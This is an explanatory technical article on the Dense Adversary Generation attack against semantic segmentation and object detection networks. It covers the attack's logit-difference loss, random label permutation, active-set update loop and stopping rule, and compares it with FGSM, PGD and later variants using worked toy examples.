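# Dense Adversary Generation (DAG): how the attack on segmentation and detection networks works, and why it needs many iterations

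## Segmentation, detection and adversarial perturbations

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) is an algorithm for attacking neural networks that label the contents of images. Given a photograph and a network, it computes a change, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network mislabel nearly every pixel or object in the picture. Xie, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). They called it "Dense Adversarial Generation" in their slides for that year's ICCV, a computer vision conference.

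Researchers use Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) to measure how easily a network can be made to give wrong outputs. It extends earlier attacks on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, to segmentation and detection networks, which make many predictions for each image.

### Segmentation networks and their scores

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to each pixel. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, built one by converting the last layers of a trained image classifier to output a coarse grid of class scores. Further layers then enlarged the grid to the size of the picture. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 object classes plus background, such a network outputs 21 raw scores, called logits, for every pixel. The pixel's label is the class with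 the largest logit. A 500×375 picture yields 187,500 labels and almost four million logits.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, and a pixel has the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "sofa". Softmax converts these to the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. The loss is −ln 0.867 = 0.14 if the pixel belongs to a cat and 2.14 if it belongs to a dog.

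An attacker can also work with the logits directly. A pixel's margin over a wrong class is the logit of its true class minus the logit of that wrong class. The cat pixel has a margin of 2 over "dog" and 4 over "sofa". Once any margin drops below zero, the network mislabels the pixel. DAG's loss is a sum of such margins.

### Detectors with one stage or two

An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) does this in two stages. First, a small network slides over the image's feature map (the output of the earlier layers). At each position, it scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes for whether they contain an object of any kind, and shifts their edges for a better fit. A 1000×600 pixel image has about 20,000 reference boxes, and many of them end up on the same object. The detector therefore applies non-maximum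 suppression, which deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. This leaves about 2,000 boxes, called region proposals.

In the second stage, the detector computes a vector of class logits for each of the best 300 proposals and corrects its box once more. A final round of suppression removes duplicate labelled boxes. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still counts this design, Faster R-CNN, as a leading choice for high-accuracy detection.

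One-stage detectors skip the proposal step. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) covers the image with a fixed set of default boxes at several scales. It outputs class scores and four position corrections for every box in a single pass, followed by non-maximum suppression. YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015) divides the image into a 7×7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all.

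A one-stage detector scores the same set of candidates whatever the image contains. In a two-stage detector, a perturbation that fools the classifier on the current proposals may also cause the first stage to produce different ones, which the classifier may label correctly.

### How researchers score the results

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100×100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third.

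For segmentation, the same ratio compares the pixels a network labels as a class with the pixels that truly belong to it. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, write it as

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels of the class that the network found, FP the pixels it wrongly added and FN the ones it missed, over the whole test set. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one.

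Two experiments help in interpreting mIoU figures. Long and colleagues shrank the correct labelling of their test images by a factor of 8 and enlarged it again, and the blurred result still scored 96.4%. Errors along object outlines therefore barely lower mIoU, so an attack that lowers it a lot must have changed the predicted class of whole regions. Cordts and colleagues tested a predictor that ignores the image and gives each position its most frequent class, and it scored roughly 10% on Cityscapes, their dataset of street scenes. An attacked network that scores lower than this is doing worse than a predictor that ignores the image.

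Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, a box is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. To score the class "dog", one ranks all boxes with that label by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real dogs found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Faster R-CNN reached 73.2% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007. An attacker can lower mAP by making the detector miss true objects or by creating false boxes that rank above correct ones.

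### The gradient and the one-step attack

Attacks of this kind use the gradient of a score with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value (three per pixel in a color image), which is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

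Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class, $L$ the cross-entropy loss and $\epsilon$ the step size. The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its magnitude. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 108 whether its gradient entry is +0.3 or +0.001, and 92 if the entry is negative. No value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The largest change to any single value is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which attackers cap to keep the change hard to see.

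Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a crude step works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose the logits 5, 3 and 1 belong to a whole picture of 224×224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and the cat-dog margin is 2. Suppose also that every entry in the gradient of that margin has the size 0.0005, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Moving every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 8/255 × 0.0005 × 150,528 ≈ 2.4, so the network now classifies the cat as a dog. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ norm raises the margin at about half the values and lowers it at the rest, and the typical net change is around 0.006. This is why networks can tolerate ordinary noise but fail on an adversarial perturbation that is no larger.

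In the best-known demonstration, an ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a step of 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold. The method also has a targeted form, in which the attacker steps down the loss for a chosen wrong class. Because the method needs only one backward pass, it is fast enough for adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it resists them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists adversarial training as a typical use of the method.

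### Projected gradient descent

The sum above is exact only for a linear model. In a deep network the gradient describes the neighborhood of the current image, and it goes out of date as the image moves. The usual remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so within a fixed limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

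The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. With $\alpha$ = 2/255 and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 100 can move to 102, 104 and so on, or reverse direction, but it always stays between 92 and 108.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how much these steps can raise the loss of classifiers on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit. The loss rose and levelled off after a small number of iterations, and the final values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated stronger perturbations might exist.

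DAG is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Yuan, He and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples* (2017) that most published attacks are of this kind. An attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks can be less effective. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues hardened by adversarial training kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transfer attacks. DAG's inventors also tested how well its perturbations transfer.

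### Two million decisions, one perturbation

A classifier makes one decision per image, so an attacker has only one margin to push below zero. Cityscapes images are 2048×1024 pixels, the resolution at which *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes* (2016) reports its scores. A segmentation network makes about 2.1 million decisions on each image, one per pixel, choosing among 19 classes each time. An attacker who wants them all wrong has to push every margin below zero with the same perturbation.

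The labels of nearby pixels depend on overlapping parts of the image. In the larger of the networks that Long and colleagues adapted, each score depends on a window 404 pixels wide, so changing one image value can affect the labels of about 160,000 pixels around it. The loss is a sum over pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the pixels' gradients, which may have opposite signs. If raising a value would increase one pixel's loss at a rate of 0.4 and reduce its neighbor's at a rate of 0.3, the sum is +0.1, so the attacker raises the value even though this makes the neighbor harder to fool.

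Detection poses a similar difficulty because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. A 500×375 picture has 187,500 pixels and almost nine billion possible boxes. The detector classifies only a few hundred of them, but the attacker cannot be sure which.

Four researchers at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg wrote two other papers attacking segmentation in the same months of 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to hide pedestrians. They took the network's own output on a Cityscapes image, gave every "person" pixel the class of its nearest non-person pixel, and used the result as the target labelling. Then they took sign steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale toward that target, capping the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. At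 a cap of about 10, which by their rule means about a dozen steps, they hid over 85% of the person pixels, while over 97% of the background kept its label. This task was easier than making every pixel in an image wrong, since most pixels only had to keep their labels.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would work on any image. They averaged the gradient over a training set and repeated a small tile of noise across the picture to avoid overfitting to the training images. One version made the network output nearly the same street scene for every input. Another removed the pedestrians from the output and left the rest mostly unchanged.

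Metzen and colleagues also described the conflict between pixels, and noticed that cross-entropy makes it worse. When a pixel already has the label the attacker wants, the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident in that label, so the pixel's gradient competes with those of pixels whose labels have not yet changed. They therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gave it the desired class with a probability above 0.75.

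Xie and colleagues cite both papers as concurrent work, but their aim was broader. They wanted to make detectors as well as segmentation networks mislabel every object in a picture.

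## The loss: lowering the true class and raising a wrong one

DAG minimizes one number, a sum over every pixel or box under attack. Xie and colleagues call each pixel or box a target and write the loss as

$$L(X) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the image and $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are its $N$ targets. The vector $f(X,t_n)$ holds the network's logits for target $t_n$ over the $C$ classes, and a subscript selects the logit for one class. The target's true class is $l_n$, and its adversarial label $l'_n$ is a wrong class that the attacker chooses in advance. Each term is therefore the margin of the true class over that wrong class. An image classifier is the special case $N=1$, where the target is the whole image.

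The attacker wants a perturbation $r$ that makes the network wrong on every target:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(X+r,t_n) \neq l_n \quad \text{for all } n$$

The cat pixel from the softmax example has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "sofa". If its adversarial label is "sofa", it adds 5 − 1 = 4 to the loss. A dog pixel with logits of 2, 4 and 3 for the same classes and the adversarial label "cat" adds 4 − 2 = 2, for a total of 6. To reduce the loss, DAG changes the image so that the true logits fall and the adversarial ones rise. The loss doesn't include box coordinates, so against a detector DAG tries to change the objects' labels but not their positions.

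### Choosing the wrong labels

The adversarial label could be any wrong class, drawn at random for each target. In practice, Xie and colleagues draw one random permutation of the classes for each image, leaving no class in place, and use it to assign every target's adversarial label. With three classes, only two such permutations exist. If one sends cat to dog, dog to sofa and sofa to cat, every dog pixel in that image has "sofa" as its adversarial label. The other runs the opposite way, so in the next image the label for dog pixels may be "cat".

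The likely advantage over drawing a label separately for each pixel is that neighboring dog pixels get the same wrong label, rather than "train" at one and "bottle" beside it. Their logits depend on overlapping parts of the image, so a perturbation that raises the "train" logit at one pixel tends to raise it at the next.

DAG does not attack background targets, a choice that Xie and colleagues say keeps the implementation simple. On PASCAL VOC, background is one of the 21 classes averaged in the mIoU, so an attack that fooled every object pixel and left the background labels intact could still leave an mIoU of up to 1/21, or 4.8%. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) object to ignoring background pixels. They argue that a real attacker has no reason to spare them, so a network should resist attacks on all pixels.

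### Any wrong answer will do

DAG pushes each target toward its adversarial label, but it succeeds as soon as the network gives the target any wrong label. Suppose a few steps change the cat pixel's logits for "cat", "dog" and "sofa" from 5, 3 and 1 to 3.5, 3.6 and 2.5. The network now labels the pixel "dog", so DAG has succeeded on it. The pixel's loss term is still 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, because the logit for "sofa", its adversarial label, is still lower than the logit for "cat".

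A negative term guarantees that the pixel is misclassified, because DAG's term is never smaller than the true class's margin over its closest rival. But as the cat pixel shows, a pixel can be misclassified without its term being negative, so driving the term below zero is often more than the attacker needs.

In the example that opens the 2017 paper, the network labelled a region of the picture "dog" before the attack, and labelled one region "train" and another "person" after it. DAG uses one permutation of the labels per image, so at most one of these can have been the adversarial label for "dog". Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, classify DAG as a targeted attack because it needs an adversarial label for every output. But its test of success is closer to that of an untargeted attack, which counts any error as a success.

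### Steering toward a chosen output

The same loss can also make a network output a chosen shape. To produce a round region of "bus", the attacker sets the adversarial label to "bus" for every pixel inside a circle and to "background" for every pixel outside it. Xie and colleagues made two images of this kind, for which a segmentation network output regions of airplane, bus and background. People could still recognize the content of one image but not of the other. These two examples show that such control is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

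Making the network predict a chosen wrong class needs a stricter test of success, because a third class can have the highest logit. If the cat pixel's logits become 2 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 2.5 for "sofa", its loss term is −0.5, but the network predicts "dog". An attacker who wants "sofa" has to continue until the "sofa" logit is the highest.

### Logit difference against cross-entropy

The obvious alternative to DAG's loss was cross-entropy summed over the targets. We can compare the two by how each responds to the logits of a single target.

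The logit difference $z_y - z_a$, with $y$ the true class and $a$ the adversarial label, has the derivative 1 with respect to $z_y$, −1 with respect to $z_a$ and 0 for every other class. These values stay the same however confident the network is. The derivatives of cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

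At its original logits, the cat pixel has probabilities of 0.867 for "cat", 0.117 for "dog" and 0.016 for "sofa". An attacker who raises the cross-entropy pushes "cat" down with a weight of 0.133, "dog" up with 0.117 and "sofa" up with 0.016. DAG pushes "cat" down and "sofa" up with a weight of 1 each.

If all the remaining probability sits on the adversarial label, the cross-entropy gradient is exactly DAG's gradient (with the sign reversed, since one loss goes up and the other down) multiplied by $1-p_y$. That factor is the target's weight in the sum:

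| Probability of the true class | Network's answer | Weight under cross-entropy | Weight under the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | right, or tied | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 0.99 | 1 |

A target contributes almost nothing to the cross-entropy gradient when the network is nearly certain of its true class, and almost the maximum when the network already gets it badly wrong. Croce and colleagues prove that in segmentation, with any number of classes, the lower and upper bounds on the size of a pixel's gradient both grow steadily as the probability of its true class falls to zero.

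A small gradient matters less in an attack on a single image classification. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole gradient by 0.01 doesn't change the step. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that cross-entropy and a logit margin perform about equally well against most classifiers, with the margin slightly better in some cases.

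Very confident classifiers are the exception, because the gradient can round to exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows this on a published CIFAR-10 defense. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, so 100 iterations of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes, made the same attack far more effective. Across 43 defended classifiers, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with a cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with a logit-margin loss.

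The size of the gradient also matters when the attacker has to balance the loss against another objective. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class by minimizing the perturbation's size plus a constant times a loss, and they compared seven losses. On MNIST digits, with the chosen class neither the easiest nor the hardest to reach, the average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with a logit difference. They attributed the gap to cross-entropy's gradient, which averaged $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times more. A constant large enough to start the search was therefore far too large by the end.

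Segmentation has a similar balancing problem inside the loss itself, because all the pixels share one perturbation. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 pixels are still classified correctly with probability 0.99, and the other 1,000 are already misclassified, with probability 0.01 on the true class. Under cross-entropy, the 9,000 have a combined weight of 90 in the gradient and the 1,000 have a combined weight of 990, so more than nine tenths of the total comes from pixels that are already misclassified. A sign step cannot correct this, because it takes the sign only after summing the pixels' gradients. With the logit difference, the weights are 9,000 and 1,000.

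The logit difference gives confident pixels their full weight, but the attack can still improve the loss by pushing an already misclassified pixel further from its true class. DAG therefore drops a target from the sum for as long as the network misclassifies it, which changes the weights in the example to 9,000 and 0. The remaining targets have equal weights, so a pixel with a margin of 15 counts as much as one with a margin of 0.1, although the next step may flip only the second.

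### The strongest competitor instead of a random class

Later researchers often run DAG with a different loss. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, give a version that compares the true class with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit:

$$L(X) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\Big\{0,\; f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - \max_{c\neq l_n} f_c(X,t_n)\Big\}$$

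For the cat pixel, the rival is now "dog", whose logit is 2 below that of "cat". The permutation had picked "sofa", which is 4 below. Each term now equals the logit gap between the true class and its strongest rival, and it reaches zero when the true class loses its lead. Because of the cut-off at zero, pixels that are already misclassified no longer contribute to the gradient. To target a chosen label map, Rony and colleagues replace $l_n$ with the desired class and flip the sign of the difference. The term then stays positive until the desired class beats all the others, which solves the third-class problem.

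Experiments on classifiers suggest how much the choice of wrong class can matter. Against an ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 0.32 to cause any error, 0.96 to reach a typical chosen class and 2.22 to reach the least likely one. The gap was narrower in ℓ∞ norm, at 0.004, 0.006 and 0.01. DAG's random labels are less of a handicap than these figures suggest, because Carlini and Wagner required the chosen class to score highest and DAG does not.

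Attacking the highest-scoring wrong class is not always the best choice. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) points out that the highest wrong logit can change during the attack, whereas a randomly chosen class stays fixed. Gowal and colleagues give an example with three classes and an input that is a single number. Moving the input to the right raises the logit of class 1, but never above that of the true class within the allowed range, while moving it to the left raises class 2 enough to overtake the true class. An attack on the strongest wrong class that starts on the right moves toward class 1 and gets stuck. With two random starts, this attack succeeds 75% of the time, while an attack that tries each wrong class in turn always succeeds.

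They saw the same effect on a real CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened. Trying each class in turn left 44.05% accuracy, and the strongest-rival style of attack left 44.51% for the same amount of computation. On MNIST the order reversed, with 88.43% for trying each class and 88.21% for the strongest rival. DAG gets little of the benefit of trying each class, because it uses one wrong class per true class and never tries the others. If the permutation assigns a class that cannot become the top-scoring one, DAG succeeds only if some other class happens to overtake the true one.

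Segmentation adds a difference that classifier experiments cannot measure. The strongest rival may be "cat" at one dog pixel and "sofa" at the next, so the variant can give neighboring dog pixels different targets, while the permutation gives them the same one. However, each pixel starts closer to an error with the variant.

Rony and colleagues also changed which pixels the attack targets. They exclude only unlabeled pixels, such as the object outlines in PASCAL VOC, so their version attacks the background too. The perturbation sizes they report for DAG were therefore measured with the strongest-competitor loss and on a harder task than the one Xie and colleagues set in 2017.

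## The update loop: active set, step and stopping rule

Xie and colleagues' DAG algorithm minimizes its loss iteratively, starting from the clean image with zero perturbation. Each iteration runs the current image through the network, finds the targets that the network still labels correctly, and changes the image slightly to push those targets toward their adversarial labels.

### One iteration

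An iteration begins with a forward pass, which gives the logits of all targets on the current image $X_m$. DAG keeps the targets whose highest logit belongs to the true class. These form the active set:

$$\mathcal{T}_m = \{\,t_n : \arg\max_c f_c(X_m,t_n) = l_n\,\}$$

At each iteration, DAG rebuilds the active set from the full list of targets, not from the previous set. A target that leaves can therefore return if a later change to the image restores its correct label. A pixel that the network misclassified in the clean image starts outside the set but joins if the perturbation happens to correct its label.

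A backward pass then gives the gradient of each active target's adversarial logit minus its true logit, summed over the set:

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m}\Big[\nabla_{X_m} f_{l'_n}(X_m,t_n) - \nabla_{X_m} f_{l_n}(X_m,t_n)\Big]$$

This is the negative gradient of DAG's loss over the active targets. Implementations sum the logit differences and backpropagate once. Xie and colleagues say that the shrinking active set saves a good deal of computation. In a segmentation network the saving must be small, because the forward pass still classifies every pixel and the backward pass runs through the same layers whether ten pixels contribute or 100,000. A two-stage detector can save more, because its second stage processes each box separately.

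DAG next rescales the result so that its largest entry, ignoring the sign, equals $\gamma$ = 0.5 on the 0–255 scale:

$$r'_m = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

If the largest entry of $r_m$ is 0.04 and another is −0.01, the first pixel value rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.125. Xie and colleagues give numerical stability as the reason for this rescaling. The size of $r_m$ depends on how many targets are active, so a fixed multiplier that suits 100,000 active pixels would barely change the image when only ten are left.

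Because of the rescaling, the steps also do not shrink as the attack nears its end. When only one target pixel remains, a step still changes the image by up to 0.5, as much as when 100,000 were active, and it shifts the margins of targets that DAG has already fooled.

Finally DAG adds $r'_m$ to the image and to the running total $r$, and the next iteration begins. In pseudocode:

```
x = clean image
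r = 0
repeat at most M times:            # M = 200 (segmentation), 150 (detection)
    z = logits of all targets on x
    active = targets whose highest logit is the true class
    if active is empty: stop
    g = gradient, with respect to x, of the sum over active targets of
        (logit of adversarial label - logit of true class)
    step = 0.5 * g / (largest absolute entry of g)
    x = x + step
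    r = r + step
return r
```

The version that Xie and colleagues printed matches the pseudocode above except that it checks for an empty active set at the head of the loop, before recomputing the set for the current image. Code that followed it exactly would enter an extra iteration, sum over no targets and divide zero by zero. Rony and colleagues' restatement puts the test right after the classification, as the pseudocode does.

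### Two targets in conflict

A toy problem small enough to work by hand shows how the loop behaves. Take an image with two pixel values, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them. The network has two targets and two classes, so each target has only one wrong class and DAG fools it as soon as its margin is negative. Suppose the margins are

$$m_1 = 1.2 - 2a + b, \qquad m_2 = 0.6 + a - 2b$$

Raising $a$ moves target 1 toward misclassification and target 2 away from it, and raising $b$ does the opposite. The downhill direction is (2, −1) for target 1 and (−1, 2) for target 2. While both targets are active, DAG adds these directions to get (1, 1) and rescales the sum to (0.5, 0.5).

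| After step | Change (a, b) | Margin of target 1 | Margin of target 2 | Active set | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | both | (+0.5, +0.5) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.1 | both | (+0.5, +0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.4 | target 1 | (+0.5, −0.25) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.75) | −1.05 | 0.6 | target 2 | (−0.25, +0.5) |
| 4 | (1.25, 1.25) | −0.05 | −0.65 | none | stop |

At step 2 the network mislabels target 2, so DAG drops it and works on target 1 alone. The next step helps with target 1 but adds 1.0 to the margin of target 2, which the network then labels correctly again. DAG needs a fourth step to make the network mislabel target 2 again.

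Without the active set, both targets would stay in the sum throughout. The image would move from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), where the margins are −0.3 and −0.9, and the attack would end after three steps. The perturbation would be larger, with an ℓ∞ norm of 1.5 against DAG's 1.25. Neither perturbation is the smallest possible, since any change just beyond (1, 0.8) fools both targets with an ℓ∞ norm slightly above 1.

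*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the same relapse in real segmentation networks. It reports that attacking only the correctly classified pixels works poorly, because the ignored pixels can become correct again after a few iterations. The paper relates this to earlier findings that adversarial perturbations are sensitive to small amounts of noise. DAG drops a pixel as soon as it crosses into the wrong class, when it is still easy to push back.

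One remedy is to keep a target in the sum until the probability of its wrong class exceeds 0.75, as Metzen and colleagues did. In the toy problem, the wrong class of target 2 has a probability of 0.60 after step 2, so this rule would have kept the target in the sum and the attack would have finished in three steps.

Keeping every target is no general cure, though. Change the margins to

$$m_1 = 1 - 3a, \qquad m_2 = 0.5 + a - b$$

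Now target 1 is far more sensitive than target 2. The downhill directions are (3, 0) and (−1, 1), and their sum (2, 1) gives a step of (0.5, 0.25). If both targets always stay in the sum, the attack repeats this step forever. It fools target 1 at once and keeps lowering that target's margin, but each step raises the margin of target 2 by 0.25, so the attack never fools target 2.

DAG takes the same first step, then drops target 1 and works on target 2. Its path is (0.5, 0.25), (0, 0.75), (0.5, 0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0.5, 1.25). Target 1 becomes correctly classified again twice, but after the fifth step the margins are −0.5 and −0.25 and the attack ends. Without the active set, DAG would need one less step in one problem but would fail in the other.

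Neither toy problem predicts how often pixels relapse in practice, because real networks are nonlinear and have far more than two targets. Both do show how relapses happen, and that they require only two targets that respond in opposite ways to the same pixel value.

### How the step differs from PGD's

PGD also changes the image a little at a time along a gradient, but it uses projection to keep the perturbation within a preset limit, as it still does in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). DAG has neither the limit nor the projection.

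Only the iteration cap limits the size of DAG's perturbation. With steps of at most 0.5 each, no pixel value can change by more than 100 on the 0–255 scale after 200 steps, or 75 after 150. Changes that large would be obvious. Actual perturbations are far smaller, because the steps partly cancel and the loop usually ends early. In the example that opens the 2017 paper, no pixel value changed by as much as 10.

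So an attacker who runs DAG chooses the damage and finds out afterwards how large a perturbation it took, whereas PGD fixes the size of the perturbation in advance. DAG's perturbation is not the smallest that would work, as the toy problem showed. Rony and colleagues describe DAG as a form of greedy algorithm that accumulates gradients until its stopping condition holds, without minimizing the norm.

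Step size also affects the outcome. Rony and colleagues ran DAG with steps of 0.003 and 0.001 on a 0–1 scale. These are 0.77 and 0.26 on the 0–255 scale, one above and one below the original 0.5. The smaller step produced fainter perturbations for some images but failed on others where the larger one succeeded.

PGD and DAG also differ in how they spread the change over the image. PGD's sign step moves every value by the full amount, whereas DAG keeps the proportions of the gradient, so only the value with the largest gradient entry moves by 0.5. For gradient entries of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02, a sign step of 0.5 changes the values by 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, while DAG changes them by 0.5, −0.125 and 0.025.

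On a full-sized image, a single outlying gradient entry can make DAG's step much less effective than a sign step. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, and their gradient entries all have size 1 except for one of size 50. By the linear estimate, a sign step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.5 × (150,527 + 50), or about 75,300. DAG moves the value with the large entry by 0.5 and each of the others by 0.01. This lowers the loss by 25 + 1,505, or about 1,530, which is roughly a fiftieth as much.

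The proportional step has little effect because it is short, but its direction is sound. Its Euclidean length is 3.9, against 194 for the sign step, so the two gain about the same per unit of length. When the gradient's entries are more uneven, the proportional step gains more per unit of length, because the gradient is the direction of steepest change by Euclidean length. The sign step is best under an ℓ∞ limit because it changes every value by the full amount allowed.

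The choice of step also interacts with the active set. When Gu and colleagues compared their own attack with DAG, they kept DAG's rule of using only the correctly classified pixels but moved the image with PGD's update. In the first toy problem, this change makes the attack fail. A sign step of 0.5 also leads to (1, 1), where only target 1 is active. The sign step turns target 1's direction, (2, −1), into a move of (+0.5, −0.5), which takes the image to (1.5, 0.5). Target 1 is misclassified there, but target 2 is correctly classified with a margin of 1.1. The next step, (−0.5, +0.5), leads back to (1, 1), and the attack alternates between the two points forever. DAG avoids this cycle because it changes the second pixel value by a smaller amount.

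A real network may not cycle so neatly. An experiment of this kind tests DAG's way of selecting pixels, not the algorithm that Xie and colleagues published. Their step could have done better or worse.

DAG always starts from the clean image, whereas attackers often start PGD from a random point within the limit, as Gu and colleagues do, and may restart it several times. DAG's only randomness comes from the permutation that assigns the adversarial labels, so running it again with a new permutation generally gives a different perturbation.

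### When the loop stops

The published version of DAG stops when the active set is empty, meaning that the network mislabels every target, or when it reaches the cap of 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection. Xie and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of images were unfinished at the cap and that the average run took roughly 30 to 55 iterations, depending on the network.

Rony and colleagues found the published rule hard to meet, because on a dataset like Cityscapes an attack rarely gets every pixel wrong even after hundreds of iterations. They also point out that the code Xie and colleagues released does not apply the rule and instead stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong.

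Image size explains much of the difficulty. Under the published rule, one correct pixel among the 2.1 million in a Cityscapes image keeps the loop running. If an attack left each pixel only a one-in-a-million chance of staying correct, independently of the others, it would get every pixel wrong in only about one image in eight. Each step that DAG takes for the last few pixels can also make others correct again.

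The released rule may also explain why so few images in the 2017 experiments reached the iteration cap. If those experiments used the released code, an attack counted as finished once it had fooled 99% of the pixels. Even the strict rule would have been easier to satisfy on PASCAL VOC than on Cityscapes, because the VOC images were much smaller and DAG left out the background.

Rony and colleagues use the same threshold for every attack they compare. They argue that, from a security point of view, a segmentation that is wrong almost everywhere already counts as a failure of the network. That is reasonable for an overall measure, but 1% of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, a 145 by 145 square, which is enough room for a whole pedestrian. An attack could meet the threshold and still leave the only person in the scene correctly labelled. Unlike mIoU, the threshold counts pixels regardless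 of class, so an attack can look more complete by one measure than by the other.

For a detector, the targets are a fixed list of box proposals that DAG selects before the first iteration. Even when the active set is empty, the detector may still correctly classify new boxes that it proposes on the perturbed image, so the choice of proposals matters a great deal.

### From the sum of steps to an image

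The finished perturbation is the sum of all the steps, $r = \sum_m r'_m$. The networks that Xie and colleagues attacked take images from which an average image $\hat{X}$ has been subtracted, so they add it back and then cut every value to the range an image can hold:

$$X_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{Trunc}_{[0,255]}\big(X + r + \hat{X}\big)$$

Xie and colleagues clip the image to the valid pixel range only once, after the loop. If a pixel has the value 254 and the steps raise it by 3, the network receives 257 during the attack, but the finished image contains 255, so part of the perturbation is lost. They saw little effect from this, which they attributed to the small size of the perturbations. Rony and colleagues avoid the issue by clipping the image before every forward pass, so their stopping test applies to a valid image.

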